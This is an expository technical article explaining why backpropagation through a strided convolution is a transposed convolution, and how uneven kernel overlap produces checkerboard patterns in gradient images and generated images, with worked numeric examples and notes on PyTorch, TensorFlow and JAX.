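# Transposed convolution as the gradient of convolution, and the checkerboard patterns it produces

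## Convolution, stride and images made from gradients

Transposed convolution is a linear operation in neural networks that turns a small grid of numbers into a larger one. Image-generating networks use it to enlarge a coarse image into a full picture. It also occurs in networks that only classify pictures, when software calculates how strongly the output depends on each input pixel. That calculation runs every convolution in the network backwards, and a convolution run backwards is a transposed convolution. In both cases, the result can contain a checkerboard pattern, a regular grid of lighter and darker pixels, regardless of what the picture shows.

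The checkerboard pattern matters most in interpretability research, the study of what a trained network has learned to compute, because many of its images come from gradients and researchers treat them as evidence about the network.

### Convolution on a small grid

A digital greyscale image is a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each number ranges from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour image stacks three such grids, or channels, for red, green and blue (Birchfield 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A convolution layer transforms the grid with a kernel, a small array of weights that the network learns during training. The kernel slides across the image, and at each position the layer multiplies every weight, or tap, by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. The sum becomes one number in a new grid, the feature map.

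Take a 5 × 5 image that is dark on the left and bright on the right, and a 3 × 3 kernel that subtracts its left column from its right column:

```
image          kernel        stride 1      stride 2
0 0 9 9 9      -1 0 1        27 27  0      27  0
0 0 9 9 9      -1 0 1        27 27  0      27  0
0 0 9 9 9      -1 0 1        27 27  0
0 0 9 9 9
0 0 9 9 9
```

The top left output is 27 because each of the three rows under the kernel contributes 9. Where the kernel lies entirely on the bright area, the products sum to 0. The kernel therefore responds to vertical edges, and it does so anywhere in the image because the same weights apply at every position. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* at artint.info points out that without this sharing, a network would have to learn to recognize a cat in the bottom left corner separately from a cat in the top middle.

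The stride is the number of pixels the kernel moves between one output and the next. At stride 2 the 5 × 5 image yields only a 2 × 2 feature map. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe an equivalent way to see this: slide the kernel one pixel at a time, then keep every second output and throw the rest away. In one dimension, with a kernel of k taps and stride s, output number n is

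y(n) = w(0)·x(sn) + w(1)·x(sn + 1) + … + w(k − 1)·x(sn + k − 1).

(Mathematicians reserve "convolution" for a version that flips the kernel first. The network learns the kernel anyway, so the machine-learning literature mostly ignores the difference.)

Designers often add a border of zeros, called padding, around the input so that the kernel can be centred on edge pixels. For an input of width i with p zeros on each side, a kernel of width k and a stride of s, the output width is (i + 2p − k)/s + 1, rounded down. With a 3 × 3 kernel, a stride of 2 and one ring of zeros, a 5 × 5 image gives a 3 × 3 map. A 6 × 6 image also gives a 3 × 3 map, but the kernel never reaches the last row and column of the padded grid.

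Real layers have many input and output channels. For each output channel, the layer convolves every input channel with a separate kernel slice and sums the results. Going from two input channels to three output channels with 3 × 3 kernels takes 3 × 2 × 9 = 54 weights. A simple nonlinear step usually follows the convolution, most often the rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Some networks also contain pooling layers, which slide a window over each channel and keep only the average or maximum of the values inside it.

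### Why some networks shrink their maps and others enlarge them

A classifier reduces perhaps fifty thousand pixels to one label. Shrinking the maps along the way keeps the kernels small and the computation manageable, according to *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014). Halving the width and height of a map leaves a quarter of the positions to process, and a 3 × 3 kernel on the smaller map covers a wider stretch of the original image. The strides of successive layers multiply. In the three classifiers that Long and colleagues adapted, the coarsest maps had a total stride of 32, so neighbouring positions in them corresponded to places 32 pixels apart in the photograph. Early networks shrank their maps by average pooling. Max pooling and strided convolution (convolution with a stride above one) later displaced it, according to *How Convolutional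 Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (2021).

Generators work in the opposite direction, enlarging a small input into an image. The generator in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) turns 100 random numbers into a small stack of feature maps, then enlarges these through four transposed convolutions into a 64 × 64 image. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and it shrinks its input by strided convolution as a classifier does. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains that building an image from coarse to fine lets the network produce the rough layout first and then fill in detail.

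### Gradients with respect to pixels

A gradient is a list of slopes: for each input number, how fast the output changes when that number alone changes slightly. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute it, and it consists of the chain rule from calculus, applied layer by layer from the output back to the input. Suppose a score S rises by 5 for each unit of an intermediate value y, and y rises by 2 for each unit of a pixel x. Then S rises by 10 for each unit of x. If the pixel feeds several intermediate values, the contributions add:

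∂S/∂x(i) = Σ over j of ∂S/∂y(j) · ∂y(j)/∂x(i).

The factors ∂S/∂y(j) make up the upstream gradient, which comes from the layers nearer the output. The factors ∂y(j)/∂x(i) are the derivatives of the layer itself. For a convolution, ∂y(j)/∂x(i) is the kernel weight that multiplied pixel x(i) when computing y(j), or zero if the kernel did not cover that pixel. A ReLU passes the gradient where its input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere, and max pooling sends the whole gradient to the position that held the maximum.

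Engineers normally use backpropagation to adjust a network's weights during training. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman instead held the weights of a trained classifier fixed and used the gradient with respect to the image to make two quite different kinds of picture.

One is the gradient image, which is computed for a particular photograph. Near a photograph I₀, the score S for a class such as "dog" is approximately linear, S(I) ≈ w·I + b, and the weights w are the gradient of S at I₀. Simonyan and colleagues computed w in a single backward pass, took its absolute value, and mapped the largest value among the three colour channels at each pixel. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score the most. They expected these pixels to lie on the object and used the maps to locate objects with some success, but a map shows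 only how sensitive the score is to small changes around one photograph.

Simonyan and colleagues' other kind of image, now usually called a feature visualization, needs no photograph. They started from a blank image and repeatedly changed it to raise the class score minus a penalty, λ‖I‖², that keeps pixel values from growing without limit. In the simplest scheme, each round computes the gradient and adds a small multiple of it to the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, started from random noise instead and mostly chose a single channel inside the network as the target. They distinguish this work from attribution, which tries to identify the parts of a given example responsible for the network's response. Gradient images are a form of attribution. A gradient image contains the output of one backward pass, while a feature visualization accumulates the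 output of many, so checkerboard unevenness that falls on the same pixels each time can build up.

### Spatial frequency, low-pass filtering and aliasing

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies across an image. The stripe pattern 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 repeats every four pixels, so its frequency is a quarter of a cycle per pixel. The finest pattern a pixel grid can hold, 0, 1, 0, 1, has a frequency of half a cycle per pixel.

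A low-pass filter, such as a blur, weakens fast variation and lets slow variation through. A simple blur replaces each value with the sum of a quarter of its left neighbour, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbour, which is a convolution with kernel (1, 2, 1)/4. It turns the finest stripe (0, 1, 0, 1) into a uniform 0.5. The four-pixel stripe (0, 0, 1, 1) becomes 0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, with half its original contrast.

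Aliasing happens when a signal is sampled too sparsely for its detail. Keeping every third value of the four-pixel stripe gives 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. These samples look like a stripe that repeats every twelve pixels of the original, but the original contains no such stripe. The same effect in time makes wagon wheels in films seem to turn backwards. To avoid aliasing, the sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency present, a rule that *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) attributes to the Nyquist theorem. If the rate cannot be increased, the remedy is to blur the signal before sampling it. This loses some detail, but according to lecture slides from the University of Rochester, blur is more acceptable to the eye than aliasing.

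A layer with stride 2 keeps every second value, so it samples in this sense. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, demonstrates the effect with the same four-pixel stripe. Max pooling over pairs at stride 2 gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but when the stripe is shifted by one pixel, the same layer gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Blurring after taking the maxima and before discarding every second one brings the two outputs much closer together, at 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and a uniform 0.75. A pixel's phase is its position within the repeating cell of a strided layer, which is even or odd at stride 2. As the example shows, phase can change a network's output a good deal.

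### The names of the operation

Transposed convolution has a confusing number of names. "Deconvolution" goes back to *Deconvolutional Networks* by Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), where the word was accurate because the model solves an inverse problem. It represents an image as a sum of feature maps convolved with filters, and finds the maps for a given image by numerical optimization. According to *Is the deconvolution layer the same as a convolutional layer?* by Shi, Caballero and colleagues (2016), the phrase "deconvolution layer" came from a later paper by Zeiler, was adopted in the software library Caffe, and spread after a successful paper on visualizing networks. By then it no longer referred to solving an inverse problem. Long and colleagues used "backwards convolution" because the operation swaps a convolution's forward and backward passes. They also noted that enlarging by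 a factor f resembles a convolution with a stride of 1/f, which explains the term "fractionally strided". Radford and colleagues preferred that term and remarked that others "wrongly" said deconvolution. "Transposed convolution" refers to the transpose of the convolution's matrix, and *ReSeg* (2015), a paper on image segmentation, already explains it that way.

Dumoulin and Visin advise against the oldest name, "deconvolution", because a true deconvolution would undo a convolution. For example, a kernel (1, 1) applied to two pixels, 3 and 5, gives 8. The transposed convolution of 8 with the same kernel is (8, 8), which has the size of the original input but not its values. *Rapid Exact Signal Scanning with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) contains the same warning. The old name is still used, for instance in the title of *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models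 via Deconvolution in Subspace* (2025).

### The pattern, and what needs explaining

When enlarged, an affected image shows a lattice of lighter and darker pixels at a fixed spacing. The unevenness along the rows multiplies with the unevenness along the columns, so the pattern resembles a checkerboard. One layer of stride 2 gives a pattern that repeats every two pixels, and further strided layers can add coarser patterns. Odena and colleagues found that the pattern in generated images is most visible in strong colours. They explain that a layer can produce the average colour from a learned constant alone, so the further a colour is from the average, the more the transposed convolution has to contribute and the more visible its pattern becomes.

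They also found the checkerboard pattern in gradients, along with a second, less orderly kind of fine noise that they suspect comes from max pooling. Olah and colleagues likewise think strided convolution and pooling account for an important part of the fine patterns in feature visualizations, but say they do not fully understand these patterns.

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) outlines how strided layers produce the checkerboard pattern. Going backwards through a strided layer spaces the coarse values out on a finer grid with zeros between them, and the kernel may fill those gaps unevenly.

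It is unclear whether removing the pattern hides anything real. Odena and colleagues wrote that some pixels end up mattering to the network far more than others "for no good reason", which acknowledges that they do matter. Backpropagation computes the slope exactly, up to rounding, so if one pixel's gradient is four times its neighbour's, a sufficiently small change to that pixel moves the score four times as far. But the difference may come from a kernel size that an engineer picked before training, and it may not hold for changes large enough to see. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether gradient noise in general encodes real features of the learned model or reflects a limitation of the method. Blurring cannot settle the question, because the 1, 2, 1 filter flattens the stripe 0, 1, 0, 1 in the same way whether the stripe came from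 the stride or from something the network learned.

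## Why backpropagation through a strided convolution is a transposed convolution

A single small layer is enough to show what backpropagation does with a stride. Take a one-dimensional image of seven pixels, x(0) to x(6), a kernel with the taps 1, 2 and 3, a stride of 2 and no padding. The layer computes three outputs:

y(0) = 1·x(0) + 2·x(1) + 3·x(2)

y(1) = 1·x(2) + 2·x(3) + 3·x(4)

y(2) = 1·x(4) + 2·x(5) + 3·x(6)

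### The layer as a matrix

Each output is a weighted sum of pixels, so the weights fit into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pixel. Call it A:

```
       x0 x1 x2 x3 x4 x5 x6
y0      1  2  3  0  0  0  0
y1      0  0  1  2  3  0  0
y2      0  0  0  0  1  2  3
```

Then y = Ax. Each row holds the same kernel, two places further right than in the row above, because the stride is 2.

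Now suppose that later layers turn y into a score S, and write g(n) for ∂S/∂y(n), so that g is the upstream gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient at pixel i is the sum over n of g(n)·∂y(n)/∂x(i), where ∂y(n)/∂x(i) is the entry of A in row n and column i. To find the gradient at a pixel, one therefore goes down that pixel's column, multiplies each entry by the matching entry of g, and adds. Doing this for every column amounts to multiplying g by the transpose of A, the matrix whose rows are the columns of A:

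∂S/∂x = Aᵀg.

This is the transposed convolution of g, which completes the proof.

If S is y(0) + y(1) + y(2), then g = (1, 1, 1) and the gradient consists of the column sums, (1, 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, 3). Pixel x(2) gets 4 because it affects y(0) through the tap 3 and y(1) through the tap 1. Its neighbour x(3) gets 2 because it affects only y(1), through the tap 2. Away from the ends, the values alternate between 2 and 4, which is the checkerboard pattern in one dimension.

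The same argument holds for other numbers and for images with more than one dimension. Dumoulin and Visin work through a 3 × 3 kernel on a 4 × 4 image. They read the image row by row into a list of 16 pixels and write the convolution, which has four outputs, as a 4 × 16 matrix. Each row contains the nine kernel weights and seven zeros, and the backward pass multiplies by the transpose of this matrix. They point out that the same kernel defines both matrices. Because a transposed convolution swaps the forward and backward passes, backpropagation through the enlarging layers of an image generator consists of ordinary strided convolutions.

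### Pasting copies of the kernel

The same product has a more visual reading. Each upstream value g(n) multiplies row n of A, and that row is just the kernel placed at position 2n. To compute Aᵀg, paste a copy of the kernel for each upstream value, scaled by that value, with each copy starting two positions after the last, and add wherever copies overlap:

```
g(0) × kernel    1  2  3
g(1) × kernel          1  2  3
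g(2) × kernel                1  2  3
sum              1  2  4  2  4  2  3
```

Fleuret's lecture notes *Transposed convolutions* describe a convolution as a series of inner products and a transposed convolution as a weighted sum of shifted kernels. In the forward pass, the layer combines three pixels into each output value, and in the backward pass it spreads the gradient of that value over the same three pixels.

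Pasting works the same way in two dimensions. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's chapter *Transposed Convolution*, both the input and the kernel are the 2 × 2 grid with rows (0, 1) and (2, 3). At stride 1 the four scaled copies overlap and make a 3 × 3 grid. At stride 2 they lie side by side without touching and fill a 4 × 4 grid:

```
stride 1        stride 2
0   0  1        0  0  0  1
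0   4  6        0  0  2  3
4  12  9        0  2  0  3
                4  6  6  9
```

### Inserting zeros and reversing the kernel

The gradient can also be computed with an ordinary convolution. *Gradients of Convolution* (2025) derives this by splitting the strided layer into a stride-1 convolution, which would give five outputs here, and a second step that keeps only outputs 0, 2 and 4. If C is the matrix of the first step and D that of the second, then A = DC. Transposing a product reverses the order of its factors, so Aᵀ = CᵀDᵀ, and the backward pass applies Dᵀ first, then Cᵀ.

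The matrix Dᵀ puts the three upstream values back in places 0, 2 and 4 and leaves zeros in the places that D discarded, so (1, 1, 1) becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 1). The matrix Cᵀ then runs the stride-1 convolution backwards. To do this as a sliding operation, add two zeros at each end and slide the reversed kernel, (3, 2, 1), over the result one step at a time:

```
spaced-out g with zeros at the ends:  0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0

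0·3 + 0·2 + 1·1 = 1
0·3 + 1·2 + 0·1 = 2
1·3 + 0·2 + 1·1 = 4
0·3 + 1·2 + 0·1 = 2
1·3 + 0·2 + 1·1 = 4
0·3 + 1·2 + 0·1 = 2
1·3 + 0·2 + 0·1 = 3
```

The pasted copies of the kernel were not reversed, but the taps appear in reverse order when we compute the gradient at each receiving pixel. Pixel x(2) is at the right end of the first kernel position and the left end of the second, so it gets the last tap times g(0) plus the first tap times g(1). Moving right through g means moving left through the kernel, so a window that slides over g has to hold the taps in reverse order.

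Fleuret illustrates the difference with a list that is zero except for a single 1. Convolving it with (1, 2, 3) at stride 1 gives a result containing 3, 2, 1, while the transposed convolution with the same kernel gives one containing 1, 2, 3. So in the strict mathematical sense, the forward pass of a convolution layer is a correlation and the backward pass is a convolution.

It is easy to overlook a missing kernel reversal. With g = (1, 1, 1), the unreversed kernel gives (3, 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, 1), which is wrong only at the two ends. The error is easier to see with g = (1, 0, 0), because the score then depends only on y(0). The gradient must be (1, 2, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0), but the unreversed kernel gives (3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

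In a layer that enlarges images, the order of the kernel's taps hardly matters. Shi and colleagues compare transposed convolution with "sub-pixel convolution", which inserts zeros and then slides the kernel without reversing it, and find that the two differ only in the order of the taps. Training can learn the taps in either order, so both layers can compute the same things. The order does matter in a gradient calculation, which has to use the kernel that the network already has.

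Shi and colleagues also show that the inserted zeros divide the kernel into separate smaller ones. At stride 2, a kernel (1, 2, 3, 4) splits into (1, 3) and (2, 4), and each produces every second output value. In the seven-pixel example, the taps 1 and 3 produce the even positions, 1, 4, 4, 3, and the tap 2 alone produces the odd positions, 2, 2, 2. The split also applies to their network for enlarging photographs threefold. Its last layer has nine 3 × 3 kernels for each of 32 input channels, which they rearrange into a single 9 × 9 kernel per channel that does the same job as a transposed convolution.

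For any stride s, kernel width k and padding p, Dumoulin and Visin compute the transposed convolution by putting s − 1 zeros between neighbouring input values, adding k − p − 1 zeros at each end, and convolving at stride 1. They assume that the forward convolution's kernel positions fit its padded input exactly. They recommend this method for understanding the operation, because most of the multiplications are by zero, and note that real software skips them.

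### The general formula

With padding, output n of a one-dimensional layer is the sum over taps a of x(sn + a − p)·w(a), where pixels outside the image count as zero. Pixel i meets tap a in output n when i = sn + a − p, so the tap in question is a = i + p − sn, and the gradient is

∂S/∂x(i) = Σ over n of g(n)·w(i + p − sn).

Taps with an index below 0 or above k − 1 count as zero. For x(2) in the example, n = 0 gives w(2) = 3 and n = 1 gives w(0) = 1, which again sum to 4. The minus sign in front of sn expresses the kernel reversal.

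When the forward pass pads its input, the backward pass crops the gradient. If the seven values had been five pixels with a zero on each side, the matrix would be the same, but the first and last entries of the gradient would correspond to the padding. Dropping them leaves (2, 4, 2, 4, 2).

Images have rows, columns and channels. Let V(c, i, j) be the input in channel c at row i and column j, K(d, c, a, e) the tap in row a and column e of the kernel from input channel c to output channel d, and b(d) a learned constant, the bias. The layer computes

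Z(d, m, n) = b(d) + Σ over c, a, e of V(c, sm + a − p, sn + e − p)·K(d, c, a, e).

If G(d, m, n) is the upstream gradient, differentiating gives

∂S/∂V(c, i, j) = Σ over d, m, n of G(d, m, n)·K(d, c, i + p − sm, j + p − sn).

In two dimensions, the tap index has one condition for rows and another for columns, so the kernel is rotated by 180 degrees, just as a one-dimensional kernel is reversed. The backward pass also sums over output channels, whereas the forward pass sums over input channels. If the small layer had a second output channel with the kernel (1, 0, 0) and the same upstream values, that channel would add (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0), and the total gradient would be (2, 2, 5, 2, 5, 2, 3).

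The convolution's bias does not appear in the gradient because it does not depend on the pixels. A transposed convolution layer in a generator usually adds its own bias, so it matches the gradient only when that bias is zero. In *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs*, Kinoshita and Kiya (2020) give the many-channel formulas without padding and state the same identity, that the gradient with respect to a strided layer's input is the transposed convolution of the upstream gradient with the layer's own kernel.

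### The inner-product test

A simple check can catch mistakes in the kernel order, the padding or the stride. The inner product of two lists of equal length is the sum of the products of matching entries. For any input x and any upstream gradient g, a matrix and its transpose satisfy

(Ax)·g = x·(Aᵀg).

For x = (1, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0), the layer's outputs are 1 + 6 = 7, 2 + 3 = 5 and 1, so Ax = (7, 5, 1), and its inner product with g = (1, 1, 1) is 13. The nonzero entries of x are in places 0, 2 and 4, where Aᵀg has entries 1, 4 and 4, so the inner product of x with Aᵀg is also 1·1 + 2·4 + 1·4 = 13. The version with the unreversed kernel gives 3 + 8 + 4 = 15, which does not match.

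An incorrect implementation can pass a single example, since two errors could cancel. But if both operations are linear, it is enough to test every pair in which x and g each contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Each test compares one entry of the matrix with the corresponding entry of the supposed transpose, so 7 × 3 = 21 tests are enough for this layer. In practice, random numbers can be used instead, because an error is very unlikely to leave the two sides equal.

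The equation also gives a second proof of the identity, which *Gradients of Convolution* uses. With g fixed, (Ax)·g is a score that depends on x. It equals x·(Aᵀg), a weighted sum of pixels, and its slope with respect to each pixel is that pixel's weight. The gradient is therefore Aᵀg. This proof doesn't require writing out a matrix, so it applies equally well to a layer with millions of inputs.

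### Why the transpose does not undo the convolution

Applying Aᵀ to the outputs of the layer does not give back the image. The input (1, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0) produced (7, 5, 1). Pasting 7, 5 and 1 copies of the kernel at positions 0, 2 and 4 gives

Aᵀ(7, 5, 1) = (7, 14, 26, 10, 16, 2, 3).

The result has the same length as the original but different values, and pixels that were 0 have become 14 and 10. The values also change in two dimensions. Another example in Dive into Deep Learning convolves a 3 × 3 image holding the numbers 0 to 8 with a kernel whose rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4). Applying the transposed convolution to the four outputs puts 400 in the centre, where the image had 4.

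No operation can recover the input from the outputs alone, because the strided layer loses information. Adding (2, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) to any input leaves all three outputs unchanged, since the change to the first output is 1·2 + 2·(−1) = 0 and the other outputs don't use the first two pixels. For example, (1, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (3, −1, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0) both produce (7, 5, 1).

The confusion persists among users of the software. In *Is F.conv_transpose2d transpose of F.conv2d?*, a thread on the forum of the neural-network library PyTorch, a user tried to reproduce a transposed convolution with an ordinary one by swapping the input and output channels. The shapes matched, but the values matched only with 1 × 1 kernels, which rotation doesn't change. Rotating the user's 5 × 5 kernel by 180 degrees as well would have made the results agree. The person who replied missed this and claimed that,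 with suitable stride and padding, the transposed convolution would return the original input.

*Gradients of Convolution* makes a related slip when it calls the step that discards samples "unitary". A unitary step and its transpose would undo each other in either order, but when the stride exceeds 1, these two do so in only one order. Inserting zeros into (5, 7) gives (5, 0, 7, 0), and keeping every second value then returns (5, 7). But keeping every second value of (5, 6, 7, 8) and then inserting zeros gives (5, 0, 7, 0), which loses the 6 and 8. The gradient derivation is still valid because it needs only the inner-product equation.

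A gradient image contains slopes, so it is not a reconstruction of the network's input. The 4 at x(2) is the slope with respect to that pixel, whatever the pixel's brightness.

### Two input sizes with the same output size

An input of length 8 also gives three outputs in this layer. A fourth kernel position would need a ninth pixel, so the eighth is unused. It adds a column of zeros to the matrix and a zero to the end of the gradient, which becomes (1, 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, 3, 0). That last entry is zero because changing the eighth pixel cannot change any output.

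Three upstream values therefore do not determine the length of the gradient. Without padding, a convolution followed by its transposed convolution preserves the length only if the input length equals the kernel width plus a whole number of strides, according to Fleuret. Seven is 3 + 2·2, while eight is not of this form. In general, s neighbouring input sizes give the same output size, and Dumoulin and Visin resolve the ambiguity with an extra number

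r = (i + 2p − k) mod s,

the remainder when one divides i + 2p − k by s. (They call it a.) The full length of the gradient is then s(o − 1) + k − 2p + r, where o is the number of outputs. For eight pixels r is 1, and the formula gives 4 + 3 − 0 + 1 = 8.

The leftover positions can fall in the padding. *Gradients of Convolution* works through an input of length 10 with a kernel of width 3, stride 2 and one zero of padding at each end. The remainder is again 1, but the kernel misses only the zero on the right, so the tenth pixel still affects the last output and can have a nonzero gradient. Real pixels at the end of a row go unused only when the remainder is larger than the padding. Always adding zeros to extend a gradient to the right length would therefore be a mistake.

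### What the identity covers

For each convolution layer, backpropagating the upstream gradient to the layer's input is exactly a transposed convolution. Other operations in the network have their own gradient rules.

A ReLU, for instance, blocks the gradient wherever its input is not positive, so the upstream gradient can vary from image to image even though the convolution's matrix is fixed. Suppose the small layer had a bias of −6, followed by a ReLU and a sum. The example image would give 1, −1 and −5 before the ReLU, so the ReLU would pass a gradient back only to the first output, and the convolution would receive g = (1, 0, 0). The gradient at the pixels would be (1, 2, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0) instead of (1, 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, 3).

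For two convolutions with a ReLU between them, the gradient is A₁ᵀRA₂ᵀg, where A₁ belongs to the layer nearer the image and R is a diagonal matrix with ones where the ReLU's input was positive and zeros elsewhere. Max pooling adds another matrix that depends on the input image. Average pooling is a strided convolution with equal, fixed weights, as Kinoshita and Kiya note, so its gradient is computed by a transposed convolution.

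Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional network, an early tool for visualizing what a unit responds to, runs convolutions backwards in the same way as backpropagation. Simonyan and colleagues showed that it differs from the true gradient at the ReLU, where it keeps a backward value if that value is positive, regardless of the sign of the ReLU's input. A later method, Guided Backpropagation, keeps a backward value only if both that value and the ReLU's input are positive, according to *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020). Images from these two methods can therefore contain the pattern that a strided layer produces, but they are not strictly gradient images.

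Training uses the gradient with respect to the kernel, which is a different calculation. The tap w(a) multiplies x(a), x(a + 2) and x(a + 4) in the three outputs, so its gradient is g(0)·x(a) + g(1)·x(a + 2) + g(2)·x(a + 4). For the example image and g = (1, 1, 1), the gradients of the three taps are 4, 0 and 3. The kernel gradient depends on the image, whereas Aᵀg for a fixed g does not. As a check, the score is also a weighted sum of the taps, and 1·4 + 2·0 + 3·3 is again 13.

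### How PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX compute it

Researchers rarely write the backward pass by hand. They define the forward pass in a library such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, and the library computes the gradients.

According to PyTorch's documentation, its transposed convolution layer, *ConvTranspose2d*, "can be seen as the gradient of Conv2d with respect to its input", where Conv2d is the ordinary convolution layer. The documentation also notes that ConvTranspose2d does not compute a true inverse, and describes the insertion of zeros at strides above 1. The layer's output_padding setting selects one of the possible output sizes but, despite its name, does not add zeros to the output.

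The connection also appears in PyTorch's *grad.py*, which contains one function for the gradient with respect to the input and another for the gradient with respect to the weights. According to the comments, the input version is the same as transposed convolution "under the hood", except that the caller must specify the input size. Both functions call the same backward routine but select different outputs from it.

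*Gradients of Convolution* tests the identity in PyTorch on its ten-pixel layer. A script fills the image, the kernel and the upstream gradient with random numbers, computes the input gradient by automatic differentiation, and compares it with the output of PyTorch's separate transposed convolution function. The two agree within the library's rounding tolerance.

TensorFlow's page for *tf.nn.conv_transpose* also says that the operation is sometimes called deconvolution but "is really the transpose (gradient)" of a convolution. Callers must supply the output shape, which removes the size ambiguity. The *ConvTranspose* page in the UXL Foundation's documentation for a library of fast neural-network routines likewise equates the operation with the gradient of a convolution with respect to its input.

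JAX's source code shows the steps most explicitly. It computes the input gradient by reversing the kernel along its spatial axes and calling the ordinary convolution routine on the upstream gradient, with an option that spaces out the gradient's values by the forward stride. This is the zero-insertion method described above. A separate rule computes the weight gradient by using the spaced-out upstream gradient as a kernel and sliding it over the layer's input.

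JAX also has a function for building enlarging layers called conv_transpose. Despite its name, it does not reverse the kernel by default, so its output generally differs from the gradient of a convolution with the same kernel. Setting transpose_kernel=True reverses the kernel, swaps its channels and makes the results match. The JAX documentation calls this "completely pointless" in typical networks because a network can learn the taps in either order, as Shi and colleagues also pointed out. Anyone using the function to check a gradient does need the setting. The JAX code in Dive into Deep Learning uses it and produces the same 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 grids as the PyTorch and TensorFlow code.

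### Why the pattern is not a numerical error

The gradient in the seven-pixel example alternates 4, 2, 4, 2 even though the example contains only small whole numbers, which a computer adds and multiplies without rounding. Real gradients do contain rounding errors, because computers store most numbers with limited precision, but in the common 32-bit format rounding a single number changes it by less than one part in ten million. According to PyTorch's documentation, the library may also choose a nondeterministic algorithm for speed on some graphics hardware, so repeated runs may not agree exactly. Neither effect explains why one pixel has twice the gradient of the next.

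The same alternation appears without backpropagation if we change one pixel at a time and run the layer forward. The example image gives outputs of 7, 5 and 1, which total 13. Raising x(2) by 1 changes the outputs to 10, 6 and 1, which total 17. Raising only x(3) by 1 gives 7, 7 and 1, which total 15. The increases of 4 and 2 match the gradient. Higher precision or a different method of differentiation would not change them, because the layer gives x(2) twice as much influence on this score as x(3).

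## When the backward pass produces a checkerboard, and when it does not

In the seven-pixel example, the even pixels affected the outputs through two taps and the odd pixels through one. The taps also differed in size. Either difference can make a gradient uneven, and the two can cancel.

### Overlap counts

The overlap count of a pixel is the number of taps through which it affects the layer's output. For a kernel of width 3 and a stride of 2, the counts away from the ends alternate 2, 1, 2, 1, because neighbouring kernel positions share one pixel. With a stride of s, a pixel is multiplied by every s-th tap of the kernel, so the counts away from the ends are equal only if s divides the kernel width. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* gives this as the basic rule for avoiding uneven overlap.

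In two dimensions, a pixel's count is the count for its row times the count for its column. A 3 × 3 kernel at stride 2 gives

```
4  2  4  2
2  1  2  1
4  2  4  2
2  1  2  1
```

The same multiplication gives the counts for other common layers. Kinoshita and Kiya use 3 × 3 kernels at stride 2 in a small classifier and 4 × 4 kernels at stride 2 in a discriminator. ResNet classifiers start with a 7 × 7 kernel at stride 2 and also contain 1 × 1 kernels at stride 2. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 cuts the image into patches with a 16 × 16 kernel at stride 16.

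| Kernel and stride | Counts within one repeating cell | Typical magnitude with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1, stride 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 × 3, stride 2 | 4, 2, 2, 1 | 2, 1.4, 1.4, 1 |
| 4 × 4, stride 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| 7 × 7, stride 2 | 16, 12, 12, 9 | 4, 3.5, 3.5, 3 |
| 16 × 16, stride 16 | 1 for all 256 pixels | 1 for all 256 pixels |

Padding shifts these counts along the grid but doesn't change them. The shift can matter when two layers take the same map as input. A 1 × 1 kernel at stride 2 sends no gradient to three quarters of the pixels, but in ResNet-18 it runs alongside a 3 × 3 kernel with one ring of zero padding. With that padding, the 1 × 1 kernel covers exactly the pixels that the 3 × 3 kernel reaches through a single tap, so the combined counts are 4, 2, 2 and 2.

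A count of 4 doesn't always mean four times the gradient, which is why the table has its last column. It does if every tap and every upstream value is 1, because the contributions are then equal and add up. Trained kernels and upstream gradients both contain positive and negative values, so the contributions partly cancel. If m contributions are independent, average zero and have the same spread, their sum has a typical size (root mean square) proportional to √m. For the 3 × 3 kernel, the pixels with the highest count then typically have twice the gradient of those with the lowest, instead of four times. For the 7 × 7 kernel, the ratio falls from 16/9 to 4/3. Adding output channels doesn't change these ratios, because 64 channels multiply every count by 64 and every typical size by 8.

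### Why the counts do not settle the matter

Suppose every upstream value is 1. Many classifiers produce a similar gradient at their last feature map, because they average each channel over all positions before computing the class scores. Every position in a channel has the same influence on the average, so the upstream gradient is constant across that channel.

Two kernels of width 3 at stride 2 have the same overlap counts but different gradients:

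```
kernel       even pixels   odd pixels   gradient away from the ends
(1, 1, 1)    1 + 1 = 2     1            2  1  2  1  2
(1, 2, 1)    1 + 1 = 2     2            2  2  2  2  2
```

In the second kernel, the single tap that reaches the odd pixels equals the sum of the two outer taps, so the gradient is flat even though the overlap is uneven.

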